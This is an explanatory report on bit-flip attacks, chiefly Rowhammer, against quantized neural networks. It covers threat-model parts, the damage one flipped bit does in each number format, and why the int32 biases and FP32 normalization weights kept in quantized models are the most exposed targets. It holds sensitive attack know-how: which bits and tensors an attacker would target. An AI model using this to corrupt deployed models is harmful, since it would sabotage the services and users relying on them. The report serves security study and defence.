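# Threat models for bit-flip attacks on quantized neural networks, and the number formats they target

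## Bit-flip attacks, stored numbers and threat models

A bit-flip attack deliberately changes a few stored bits of a deployed neural network to alter its behaviour. A trained network consists of numbers called parameters or weights, which the computer running it holds in memory as zeros and ones. Flipping one of these bits changes a number and every later computation that uses it. Depending on which bits the attacker flips, the network may lose all its accuracy, or it may give one wrong answer that the attacker wanted and otherwise work normally.

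A bit-flip attack differs from the better-known adversarial input, a picture or text altered slightly so that an intact network misreads it. The altered input affects only the network's answer to that input, while a flipped bit stays in the model and can affect its answers to all later inputs. Training-time poisoning also damages the model, but it happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or process so that the network learns bad values. Researchers who study bit flips usually rule out poisoning. For instance, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model's owner trained it securely or obtained it from a trusted source.

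Accidental memory errors are harder to distinguish from an attack, because both physically consist of a bit with the wrong value. Networks tolerate accidental errors well. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Such results are weak evidence about attacks, since an attacker has no reason to pick bits at random, but they contributed to a belief that corrupting parameters was a poor way to attack a network.

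### Rowhammer

An attacker can flip bits by lowering the supply voltage, disturbing the clock or firing a laser at the chip. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) notes that these methods generally require physical access. Rowhammer requires only a program running on the machine, and it accounted for 45.5% of the articles the survey counted, the largest share.

Ordinary computer memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, the cell. Cells are arranged in rows, and a single wire, the wordline, switches on a whole row. To read anything in a row, the memory controller raises the voltage on that wire and copies the row into a buffer, which restores the charge as it reads. The controller then closes the row. Because charge leaks away, the controller also has to refresh every row regularly, at least once every 64 milliseconds under the DDR3 standard.

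Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory by making the controller open and close the same row many times between two refreshes. The voltage swings on the wordline make some cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge faster, and a cell that loses too much before its next refresh loses its bit. The hammered row stays intact because each opening refreshes it. The program never writes to the neighbouring rows and needs no permission to access them, and they may well belong to another program. Kim and colleagues produced errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013, with as few as 139,000 openings of a row. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) gives figures of 10,000 for DDR4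 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, two later kinds of memory. The 139,000 came from hammering a single row, so the three figures may not be strictly comparable, but newer memory is clearly still vulnerable.

Few cells can be flipped. In the worst module that Kim and colleagues tested, about one cell in 1,700 flipped. Abumandour and colleagues cite a later measurement of 40 DDR4 modules, which found between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. At the median, a 4 KiB page (the usual unit in which an operating system allocates memory) holds about one flippable bit. On the most resistant module, only about one page in 280 holds any.

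The cells that flip are those that were slightly weaker than the rest when they left the factory, so each memory module has its own pattern of flippable bits. Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues (2023), in *FP-Rowhammer*, used that pattern as a fingerprint and told 98 modules apart with 99.91% accuracy. An attacker therefore has to find the flippable bits and cannot choose where they are. Even a bit known to be flippable does not flip every time. Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, call the errors "predictably repeatable" and say that a cell that has flipped once is very likely to flip again. Venugopalan and colleagues found the flips less repeatable. In one stretch of memory, two rounds of hammering flipped entirely different bits, and over eight rounds some bits flipped again while others did not. So the set of weak cells is a lasting property of the chip, but each cell in it flips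 with its own probability.

The attacker also needs a cell that flips in the right direction. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) traces the flips to electrons moving into a cell, which changes a 1 to 0, or out of it, which changes a 0 to 1. On the DDR4 chips in that study, hammering a neighbouring row on one side flipped a given cell in one direction only. A cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 is useless to the attacker if the model stores a 0 there.

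### How a quantized model stores its numbers

What a flip does to a network depends on how the flipped bit encodes a number. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each number as a short integer, the code, together with a shared multiplier, the scale, which turns codes back into real values:

value = scale × (code − zero point)

The zero point is the code that stands for exactly 0.

An 8-bit code can take 256 values, from −128 to 127. If the values in a tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) run from −1.0 to 4.1, the range of 5.1 divides into 255 steps of 0.02. This step size is the scale, and the zero point, the code that represents 0, is −78. A weight of 0.747 lies 37.35 steps above zero, which rounds to 37, so the stored code is 37 − 78 = −41. When the network runs, the computer recovers 0.02 × (−41 + 78) = 0.74, a rounding error of 0.007. If an attacker flips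 the bit worth 64 in that code, the weight moves by 64 × 0.02 = 1.28 and ends at −0.54. That is a serious error for one weight, but no single flip in this code can move the weight by more than 2.56, whereas some other formats permit far larger changes.

Many schemes use symmetric quantization, which fixes the zero point at 0. The scale is then the largest absolute weight divided by the largest code.

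The number of weights that share a scale affects how precisely each one is stored. With one scale per tensor, the largest weight sets the step for all of them. If that weight is 2.54, the step is again 0.02, and a channel (the slice of weights that feeds one output) whose weights all lie between −0.06 and 0.06 can use only the codes from −3 to 3. If each channel has its own scale, the step for that channel is about 0.0005 and its weights can use the full range of codes. Some formats for language models use a separate scale for each block, a short run of consecutive codes.

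The damage an attacker can do by corrupting one scale depends on how many weights share it. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If the whole tensor shares one scale, corrupting it distorts all of them. If each channel has its own scale, there are 4,096 scales, and each affects 4,096 weights. If each block of 32 weights has its own, there are 524,288 scales, and each affects 32 weights. Smaller groups therefore also give the attacker more scales to target.

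### The attacks of 2019

In 2019, Hong and colleagues studied image classifiers that store weights as unquantized 32-bit floating-point numbers. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 of these networks and measured the accuracy after each flip. Most had at least one parameter where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that 40 to 50% of a model's parameters contain a bit whose flip removes more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. These losses came from a huge increase in the parameter's value. Quantization looked like a remedy, because low-precision weights cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to 1 or 2% in networks that read handwritten digits.

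In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan attacked quantized networks. Their main example was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It used 8-bit weights, symmetric quantization and one scale per layer, and its weights took up about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 of these bits at random lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 bits chosen by a search lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy does not fall to zero, as it can with adversarial inputs, because the same damaged weights classify every image. Rakin and colleagues also tried 6-bit and 4-bit weights on smaller networks and found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed.

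The figure of 13 is a median over five trials, with the flips simulated rather than induced by hammering real memory. The search could choose any of the 93 million bits, whereas a real module with 33 flippable bits per million would allow far fewer choices. The search also had access to the weights and used a batch of 256 test images. The result is therefore solid evidence that flipping a few bits can ruin a quantized network, but much weaker evidence that an attacker on a shared server could flip those bits.

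### The parts of a threat model

The two ResNet-18 results, in which 100 flips were harmless and 13 were ruinous, are both correct because the attackers differed in what they could know and do. A threat model specifies an attacker's knowledge and abilities, and it has six parts.

An attacker may aim to reduce the whole model to chance accuracy, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, or to make it get particular inputs wrong while still getting the rest right. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the parameter values, an architecture-only attacker knows the operators and tensor shapes but no values, and some attackers know nothing about the model. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* justifies assuming full knowledge by arguing that a defender should not underestimate the enemy. That assumption is sensible for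 testing a defence, but it leads to overestimates of how likely an attack is.

Access to the machine covers what the attacker can run there, with what privileges, and whether that program shares physical memory with the victim. The ability to flip bits is separate. Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip a chosen bit, from a blind one, who cannot control where a flip lands, and they observe that a blind attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the model. Writers who assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model but say little about control over where flips land therefore omit much of what makes that knowledge useful.

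The last two parts, deployment and defences, describe the victim. Deployment includes the number format, whether the weights change while in service, and whether they are stored in ordinary server memory or on a graphics processor (GPU). Defences should be listed individually because a general label leaves out too much detail. For example, the common kind of error-correcting code (ECC) repairs one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, but Kim and colleagues counted more than 180,000 words with two wrong bits in their worst memory module.

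The table sets out how two papers fill in the six parts.

| Part | Rakin and colleagues | Abumandour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chance accuracy | Chance accuracy |
| Knowledge | Weights, gradients, a batch of test images | Operators and tensor shapes |
| Access to the machine | Not modelled | Unprivileged program on the victim's machine |
| Power to flip bits | Any chosen bit, in simulation | Rowhammer; any bit within the target tensors |
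| Deployment | Quantized image classifiers, weights fixed | Quantized image classifiers and language models; fine-tuning may continue |
| Defences | No integrity check | Up-to-date software and Targeted Row Refresh, a Rowhammer countermeasure inside the memory chips |

### One case, changed a part at a time

Suppose an insurer sorts photographs of damaged cars with an 8-bit classifier. The insurer downloaded the model from a public site and runs it unchanged on a rented server with no ECC memory. Another customer of the same server wants to wreck the service, has the public weights, and can place the model's data over memory cells that can be flipped, accurately enough to hit chosen bits. Under these assumptions the threat is credible, and the experiments on ResNet-18 suggest that about a dozen flips would be enough.

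In a variant where only the attacker's knowledge differs, the insurer retrains the model on its own photographs and keeps the new weights private. A list of target bits worked out from the public copy is then out of date, and random flips will achieve very little. But if the insurer retrained only the last layers, the early ones still match the public copy, and Hong and colleagues identify that overlap as an opening for attackers. Keeping the weights private also protects the insurer less than it would have in 2019, because Abumandour and colleagues have built an attack that needs no parameter values.

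If the weights are public but the attacker cannot choose which bits flip, full knowledge of the model does not help. The flips land wherever the weak memory cells happen to be, mostly in 8-bit codes, where they do little harm. Even an attacker who can choose the bits cannot use Rowhammer if the classifier runs on a server that nobody else uses, because the attack requires running a program on the same machine as the model. This holds however much the attacker knows.

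The insurer is worse off if the model's weights are stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers and everything else stays as it was at the start, because one well-chosen flip may be enough to do what took a dozen in the quantized model.

Finally, suppose the insurer compares the weights with a clean copy every hour and reloads them if they differ. This would stop an attacker who wants to take the service down permanently, but one who wants a single fraudulent claim approved could still succeed, because the damage needs to last only a few minutes.

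## What one flipped bit does in each number format

The insurer with 32-bit weights is worse off because those weights are floating-point numbers, in which a single bit can decide how large a number is. Floating point is scientific notation in binary. Each number has one sign bit (s), some exponent bits that set its size and some mantissa bits that give its digits:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

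Here e is the whole number encoded by the exponent bits, and the bias is a constant subtracted from e to allow negative powers. The mantissa bits m follow the binary point in 1.m, so that factor is at least 1 and less than 2. FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits and a bias of 127. A weight of 0.01 equals 1.28 × 2^−7, so e is 120 and the exponent bits are 01111000.

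Flipping the sign bit turns 0.01 into −0.01, a change of twice the weight's magnitude. Flipping the top mantissa bit raises the significand from 1.28 to 1.78, which increases the weight to about 0.014. Because the significand 1.m is at least 1, no mantissa flip can change a number by more than half its magnitude, and flipping each lower bit changes the value by half as much as flipping the bit above it. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes 0.01 by about one ten-millionth of its value.

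### The exponent rule

Exponent bits do far more. Number them from the low end, starting at 0, so that bit p contributes 2^p to e. If bit p flips from 0 to 1, e grows by 2^p, and since the value contains the factor 2^e, the value grows by a factor of 2^(2^p). If bit p flips from 1 to 0, the value shrinks by the same factor. In short:

new value = old value × 2^(±2^p)

Moving up one exponent bit squares the factor, which runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) for bit 7. In a weight of 0.01, bit 7 is 0. Flipping it raises the stored exponent e from 120 to 248 and the weight to about 3.4 × 10^36.

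The rule applies only to normal numbers. When all the exponent bits are 0, the leading 1 in 1.m becomes a 0 so that the format can represent zero and very small values, called subnormal numbers. Under the rule, a stored zero would stay zero, because zero times any factor is zero, but flipping its top exponent bit produces 2 in FP32 and in every other floating-point format discussed here. Pruning a network, which sets many of its weights to zero, therefore does not make it safer.

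### BF16 and FP16

BF16 is a 16-bit format common in language models. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalogue of number formats, describes it as the upper 16 bits of an FP32 number, which are the sign, all 8 exponent bits and the first 7 mantissa bits. A flip can do the same damage as in FP32, such as turning 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36. Converting a model from FP32 to BF16 halves its size by removing only harmless bits. The number of dangerous bits stays the same, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one.

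*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for error correction in AI hardware memory, gives the ratio of new value to old when one bit of a BF16 number flips. The ratio is −1 for the sign bit. For exponent bits 7, 6 and 5 it is 2^±128, 2^±64 and 2^±32, falling to 2^±1 at exponent bit 0. Flipping the first or second mantissa bit changes the value by at most a half or a quarter of its size, respectively, and flipping all seven at once changes it by less than its size. The error also depends on the starting value. Multiplying a weight of 0.000001 by 65,536 produces only 0.066, which may be an unremarkable weight, while multiplying 0.5 by 2^128 produces about 1.7 × 10^38.

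FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. Flipping the top exponent bit, bit 4, from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. This is far smaller than the BF16 result, but still about 5,000 times the largest legitimate value in a tensor whose weights reach 0.127.

### Which direction does harm

Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks a weight, at worst to zero, so the change is never larger than the weight itself. Only a flip from 0 to 1 increases a weight's magnitude, so which flips matter depends on the bits already in memory. In all the floating-point formats here, the top exponent bit is 0 for magnitudes below 2 and 1 otherwise. Trained FP32 weights mostly have magnitudes well below 2, so their top exponent bit is nearly always 0.

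Nearly all the danger in an ordinary FP32 weight comes from the top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues point out that the next three exponent bits are all 1 for any value between about 0.00003 and 2, which covers most parameters, so flipping them only shrinks the weight. For 0.01, whose exponent bits are 01111000, the exponent flips that enlarge it are the top bit and the lowest three, but the lowest three give only 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02.

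Their counts match this. In LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, 28,902 flips from 0 to 1 each removed more than a tenth of the accuracy, and no flip from 1 to 0 did. In a version of AlexNet trained on small colour photographs, 1,185,964 flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage, and again none from 1 to 0. A weak memory cell that can only drop from 1 to 0 is therefore almost useless to an attacker targeting weights of this kind.

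A huge weight does harm by producing a huge output that outweighs everything else in the layer, but some networks block part of this effect. Hong and colleagues found that positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones. They attribute this to ReLU, a function many networks apply after each layer to replace negative results with 0. In one digit-recognition network, replacing ReLU with a variant that lets negative results through raised the share of vulnerable parameters from 50.2% to 99.2%, while capping the outputs at 6 instead lowered it to 1.4%. So the number format determines how large a corrupted weight can become, but the rest of the network affects how much of that error reaches the answer.

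Ko and colleagues tested how bit position affects errors in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, by flipping bits at random in one position at a time. Errors in sign and mantissa bits did not significantly change its score on four-way multiple-choice questions until about one such bit in 100,000 was wrong. When they flipped the top exponent bit, an average of 1.5 flips per run brought the score close to chance in 10 runs out of 100. At an average of 0.15 flips per run, the score still collapsed in one run out of 100.

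This is good evidence that bit position matters but weaker evidence about attacks on stored weights. The flips fell on both weights and activations (the intermediate results a network computes as it runs), and by the paper's count there were 156 billion activations and one billion weights. More than 99% of the flips must therefore have hit activations, which the model discards, whereas a corrupted weight affects every later input. Ten collapses came from roughly 150 flips, so most flips of even the top exponent bit did not ruin the run.

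In the same paper, Ko and colleagues found that two Llama models lost accuracy at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the image classifier ResNet-50 did. They suspect the cause is how transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass extreme values from layer to layer. That may be right, but the error rate is per bit, so a model that stores more numbers also receives more flips at the same rate, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

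### Infinity and NaN

In FP32, BF16 and FP16, an exponent of all 1s represents infinity if the mantissa is zero and NaN ("not a number") otherwise. NaN is the result of an undefined operation, such as subtracting infinity from infinity.

Any number from 1 up to (but not including) 2 has an exponent of the form 0111…1, one flip away from all 1s. If the top exponent bit flips, a weight of 1.0 becomes infinity and a weight of 1.5 becomes NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, and infinity becomes NaN when the network multiplies it by zero. NaNs can spread through a whole model within a few layers. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the service, but the operator can detect it with a check that takes very little compute. A large finite error, by contrast, may leave the model giving wrong answers that look ordinary.

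### FP8

In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined two 8-bit floating-point formats, each named for its number of exponent and mantissa bits. E4M3 has an exponent bias of 7, and E5M2 has one of 15. They recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. A deployed model is therefore more likely to store its weights in E4M3.

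E5M2 is essentially FP16 with eight fewer mantissa bits. It has the same factor of 65,536 and encodes infinity the same way, so flipping the top exponent bit again turns 1.0 into infinity. A weight of 0.01 rounds to 0.0098, and the same flip turns it into 640.

E4M3 has no infinity and only one NaN pattern for each sign, in which every exponent and mantissa bit is 1. This raises its largest value from 240 to 448. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 therefore gives 256 rather than infinity. Of the values from 1 up to 2, only 1.875 becomes NaN. The weight 0.01 falls in E4M3's subnormal range, where the nearest value is again 0.0098, and the same flip turns it into 3.25.

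Those figures assume that the code represents the weight directly. FP8 models commonly also use a scale, which changes the result a great deal. Micikevicius and colleagues describe the usual approach of choosing the scale so that the largest value in the tensor maps close to the largest value in the format. If the largest weight is 0.127, it gets the code for 448, and a weight of 0.01 gets the code for 36, with exponent bits 1100. Because the top exponent bit of the 0.01 weight is already 1, flipping it shrinks the weight to 0.00004. The worst flip is in exponent bit 1, which multiplies the weight by 4, to about 0.041.

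With this kind of scale, no finite code represents a value larger in magnitude than the tensor's largest weight, so a flip cannot produce one. The largest possible change comes from flipping the sign bit of the largest weight, which moves it from 0.127 to −0.127. The enormous errors in FP32 and BF16 come from the unused range between the actual weights and the format's maximum, and scaling removes most or all of that range. Scaling also makes vulnerable top exponent bits rare: if the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, only about 1.4% of them have a 0 in that bit.

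A single flip can still produce NaN in a scaled E4M3 tensor. The largest weight is stored as 448, whose exponent and mantissa bits are all 1 except the lowest mantissa bit. Flipping that bit, usually the least harmful one to flip, turns the weight into NaN. In a scaled E5M2 tensor, even the weight 0.01 can become infinity, because it is stored as 4,096, with exponent bits 11011, and one flip can change the 0 to a 1.

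Hardware that guards against overflow does not help here, because the flip changes the code after conversion. For example, *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) documents a setting that controls whether a value beyond 448 becomes NaN or is reduced to 448 during conversion to E4M3.

### INT8 and INT4

Integer codes have no exponent, so flipping a given bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount. In two's complement, the usual signed notation, the bits of an 8-bit code are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

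If the same weight, 0.01, is stored as an 8-bit integer with symmetric quantization, and the largest weight in its tensor is 0.127, the scale is 0.127 / 127 = 0.001 and the weight's code is 10, or 00001010. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 from the code, giving −118, so the weight falls by 0.128 to −0.118. Flipping the next bit instead would change the weight to 0.074, and flipping the lowest bit would change it to 0.011.

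INT4 has codes from −8 to 7. The scale is now 0.127 / 7, or about 0.018, so a weight of 0.01 rounds to the code 1. Flipping the top bit gives −7, which represents −0.127, so the weight changes by about 0.145.

In both cases the worst flip moves the weight by roughly the largest weight in the tensor, and this follows from how the scale works. Call the largest weight M and the number of bits B. The largest code is 2^(B−1) − 1, and it stands for M. The top bit is worth 2^(B−1), exactly one step more. Flipping it therefore moves a weight by

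M × 2^(B−1) / (2^(B−1) − 1)

which is 128/127 of M in INT8 and 8/7 of M in INT4. The size of the weight under attack does not enter into it. With a zero point, where the codes cover the range from the smallest weight to the largest, the worst flip moves a weight by about half that range.

An outlier can therefore make every flip in its group worse. If one weight is ten times larger than all the others, flipping the top bit of any other weight changes that weight by at least ten times its own size. Giving each channel its own scale confines this effect to the outlier's channel.

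The direction of a flip also matters less in INT8 than in FP32. The top bit is 0 in positive weights and 1 in negative weights, so flipping it from 0 to 1 lowers a positive weight, and flipping it from 1 to 0 raises a negative weight by the same amount. A memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 is of little use against FP32 weights, but it can cause the largest possible single-bit change in any negative INT8 weight. Quantization therefore reduces the harm from the worst flip but lets the attacker use vulnerable cells that flip in either direction.

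In LeNet-5, Hong and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49.0% with 32-bit floats to zero with 8-bit codes. It was 1.0% when every weight outside the first layer was reduced to −1 or 1, and most of those vulnerable parameters were in the first and last layers.

The zero applies only to single flips in a small network with an easy task. Each of the 13 flips that ruined the 8-bit ResNet-18 stayed within the limit described here. The limit also applies only to the codes, not to the scales or the 32-bit biases that many quantized models keep.

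### The 4-bit float E2M1

E2M1 is the element format in MXFP4 and NVFP4, two block formats for language models. It has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, with a bias of 1 and no infinity or NaN. *Float stored in 4 bits*, from the documentation for the ONNX network exchange format, lists its eight magnitudes. These are few enough to show every flip.

| Stored size | After a top exponent flip | After a low exponent flip | After a mantissa flip |
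|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

In FP4 (E2M1), flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a normal value by 4, so 1 becomes 4. But 0.5 becomes 3, because it is subnormal. Flipping this bit changes the magnitude by at most 4.5, from 1.5 to 6 or back. Flipping the sign bit can change the value by as much as 12, from 6 to −6.

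One flipped bit can change a small weight less in E2M1 than in INT4, but it can change a large weight more. In a block whose largest weight M is 0.127, E2M1 with a scale of 0.127 / 6 stores a weight of 0.01 as 0.5, or about 0.011. The worst flip turns the 0.5 into 3, or about 0.064, a change of 0.053. In INT4, the same weight could change by 0.145. But flipping the sign of the largest weight in E2M1 changes it by 2M, while a flip in INT4 changes any weight by at most 8/7 of M.

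M is also the largest weight in a much smaller group here. According to *MXCode* (2026), MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 elements and NVFP4 blocks of 16, each with one shared scale, so an outlier affects only the other weights in its block. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, so its figures would differ somewhat from these.

### Comparing the formats by experiment

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, compared number formats under random bit flips as part of a study of networks that store lookup tables instead of weights. From their formulas, they rank binary weights as the most resilient, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale and zero point, and finally floating point. They then tested small networks with one hidden layer on tasks such as recognizing digits and spoken keywords, repeating each measurement about 100 times. Accuracy fell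 to chance in FP32 and FP16 networks when about one bit in 100,000 was flipped, while binary networks remained usable up to about one in 1,000.

The gap between floating point and integers agrees with the arithmetic above. If anything, their formula understates the gap, because it leaves out flips that produce infinity or NaN. They also report that networks are generally more resilient at lower precision, which the formula explains less well. If each bit flips with a small probability q, the expected squared change in a B-bit code is about q × (4^B − 1)/3, which is 21,845q in INT8 and 85q in INT4. These figures are in squared quantization steps, and INT4 steps are much larger. In squared weight units, under symmetric quantization, the expected change is 1.35qM² for INT8 and 1.73qM² for INT4, so INT4 is slightly worse. Binary weights are resilient for another reason. They all have the same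 magnitude, so a flip never changes one by more than twice its own value, while a flip can change a small INT8 weight by many times its value.

In *Not All Faults Are Equal*, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) measured errors at a lower level, on a simulated processor multiplying matrices. They flipped single bits in the numbers entering its arithmetic units, 1,000 times for each field of each format. Exponent flips caused the largest errors, with the worst cases in FP32 and BF16. Errors were much smaller in FP16 and smallest in E5M2, a form of FP8. The exponent rule explains most of this ranking, but not why E5M2 did better than FP16, since both have the same number of exponent bits. The researchers measured errors in matrix products and did not run a neural network, so their results confirm the ranking of formats but don't show how much accuracy a model would lose.

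These experiments used random flips, so the worst-case figures better indicate the damage an attack could do. For formats that use a scale, the largest weight in the tensor or block is 0.127 in the table. "1.0" means a stored code of 1.0 before scaling.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Bias | Largest finite code | Effect of the top exponent or integer bit | 0.01 after its worst flip | 1.0 after a top exponent flip |
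|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 127 | 3.4 × 10^38 | × 2^±128 | 3.4 × 10^36 | Infinity |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 127 | 3.4 × 10^38 | × 2^±128 | 3.4 × 10^36 | Infinity |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 15 | 65,504 | × 2^±16 | 655 | Infinity |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 15 | 57,344 | × 2^±16 | 640 unscaled, infinity scaled | Infinity |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 7 | 448 | × 2^±8 | 3.25 unscaled, 0.041 scaled | 256 |
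| INT8 | 8-bit integer | None | 127 | ± 128 steps | −0.118 | Not applicable |
| INT4 | 4-bit integer | None | 7 | ± 8 steps | −0.127 | Not applicable |
| E2M1 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1 | 6 | × 2^±2 | 0.064 | 4 |

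## Values that a quantized model keeps at higher precision

The argument that quantization protects a model is that one bit flip can change a quantized weight only by a limited amount. A flip changes an INT8 or INT4 weight by at most roughly the largest weight that shares its scale, whereas a flip in an FP32 exponent can raise a weight to 10^36. Each output of a layer is a sum over hundreds or thousands of weights, so an error of that limited size in one of them rarely changes the model's answer. Nearly all the bits in a quantized model belong to these weights, so a random flip will almost certainly land in one and do no visible harm.

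The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that a flip is equally likely to land on any stored bit. This assumption is reasonable for accidental memory errors but wrong for an attacker who can target a particular tensor, even if they cannot target a particular bit, because nearly every quantized model keeps some numbers in a much wider format.

For random flips, the measurements mostly support the argument. In the six 8-bit image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits. Up to 64 random flips barely changed the median accuracy of five of the networks. The sixth, DS-CNN, recognizes spoken commands and is so small that 32-bit numbers make up 9.7% of its parameter bits. Sixty-four random flips would hit those numbers about six times on average, and DS-CNN fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of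 runs.

In four language models, 8-bit weights held over 99.96% of the bits, and random flips reduced the models to chance-level performance in at most 12.5% of runs. The tensors kept at higher precision hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips have at most a 2.6% chance of hitting one, which is too low to explain most of those failures. The rest must have come from the quantized weights or from scales stored among them. So a small error in a language model is usually harmless, but not always.

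Median damage can also understate the risk from random flips. Suppose wide tensors hold 1% of a network's bits, and a flip there does 1,000 times as much damage as a flip elsewhere. About 99% of random flips are then nearly harmless, but the average damage per flip is about 11 times what it would be if every bit belonged to a weight code. An attacker who can target the wide tensors does 1,000 times as much damage with each flip as a flip elsewhere would do.

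### What stays wide

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to every output of a channel. To compute those outputs, integer-only hardware multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and sums the products. A single product can exceed 16,000, so adding three could overflow a 16-bit total. The hardware therefore keeps the running total, called the accumulator, in a 32-bit integer (int32). The software also stores the bias as an int32 so that the hardware can add it directly to the accumulator.

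Precision is another reason to keep biases wide. Rounding errors in thousands of weights partly cancel, while a rounding error in a bias shifts every output of its channel the same way. The extra width also takes little memory. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, a master's thesis that reported an earlier form of the attack, Abumandour (2024) found that wide values took up between 0.3% and 4.1% of each of seven models. The highest figure is again for DS-CNN. Abumandour seems to have divided by the size of the whole model, 56 KB, which would explain why this figure is lower than 9.7%.

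Runtimes store biases in different formats. TensorFlow Lite, a runtime for phones and small devices, uses int32 in its integer-only mode. Abumandour wrote that the PyTorch framework, in version 2.3, converts biases to int32 when it quantizes an already trained model, but Abumandour and colleagues wrote that PyTorch's quantized operators keep them in floating point. Anyone assessing a real deployment should check which format it uses, because a random flip is much more likely to do harm in one than in the other.

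Quantized models also keep normalization weights at higher precision. Networks repeatedly rescale their intermediate results to keep them from becoming too large or too small, and the rescaling involves square roots and reciprocals, which are sensitive to rounding. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Abumandour and colleagues report that the official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp inference program, store these weights in FP32.

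Some quantized models also keep the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, at higher precision. The table is large, and a corrupted row affects only text containing that row's token, unless the model also uses the table to score its output. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, targets normalization weights and attention biases in language models rather than embeddings.

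Gongye and Fei note in *One Flip Away from Chaos* that CPUs often use FP32 quantization scales, while specialized accelerators typically use integer scales.

### One flip in a 32-bit bias

An int32 bias uses the accumulator's scale, which is the weight scale multiplied by the activation scale. If the bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit k gives:

new bias = old bias ± scale × 2^k

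The weight scale in the INT8 example is 0.001. If the activation scale is 0.02, the accumulator's scale is 0.00002, and a bias of 0.5 has the code 25,000. If the layer then converts its results to 8-bit outputs with a scale of 0.05, it clips anything outside the range from −6.4 to 6.35.

| Flipped bit | Change in the bias | Effect on the channel's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 0.00002 to 0.041 | Less than one output step |
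| 12 to 19 | 0.082 to 10.5 | A shift of about 2 to 210 steps |
| 20 to 31 | 21 to 42,950 | Every output stuck at one end of the range |

Flipping any one of 12 of the 32 bits pins the channel at one end of its range, whatever the input. In an image classifier, this happens at every position in every image. The largest change a single flip can make to an 8-bit weight in the same layer is 0.128. Since activations cannot exceed 2.56 in magnitude, that flip changes an output by at most 0.33.

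The bias code has the same weakness as FP32 weights, a wide gap between the values in use and the largest value the format can hold. A code of 25,000 needs only 15 bits of the int32, and flipping any higher bit changes the code by more than its own value. The attacker does not need to know the bias, because flipping bit k changes it by scale × 2^k whatever its value. Whether a memory cell flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 also matters little, as in INT8, because the upper bits are all 0 in a small positive bias and all 1 in a small negative one.

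An attacker who cannot choose which bit to flip is less likely to cause ruinous damage in a floating-point bias than in an int32 one. In an FP32 bias of 0.5, only flipping the top exponent bit is ruinous, compared with 12 of the 32 bits when the same bias is stored as int32.

Storing the weights in fewer bits does not protect the bias, and can make bit flips in it more damaging. With INT4 weights, the weight scale in the example rises from 0.001 to 0.018. If the activations keep their scale, flipping any given bit of the bias changes the channel's output by 18 times as much, and 16 of the 32 bits can saturate the channel instead of 12.

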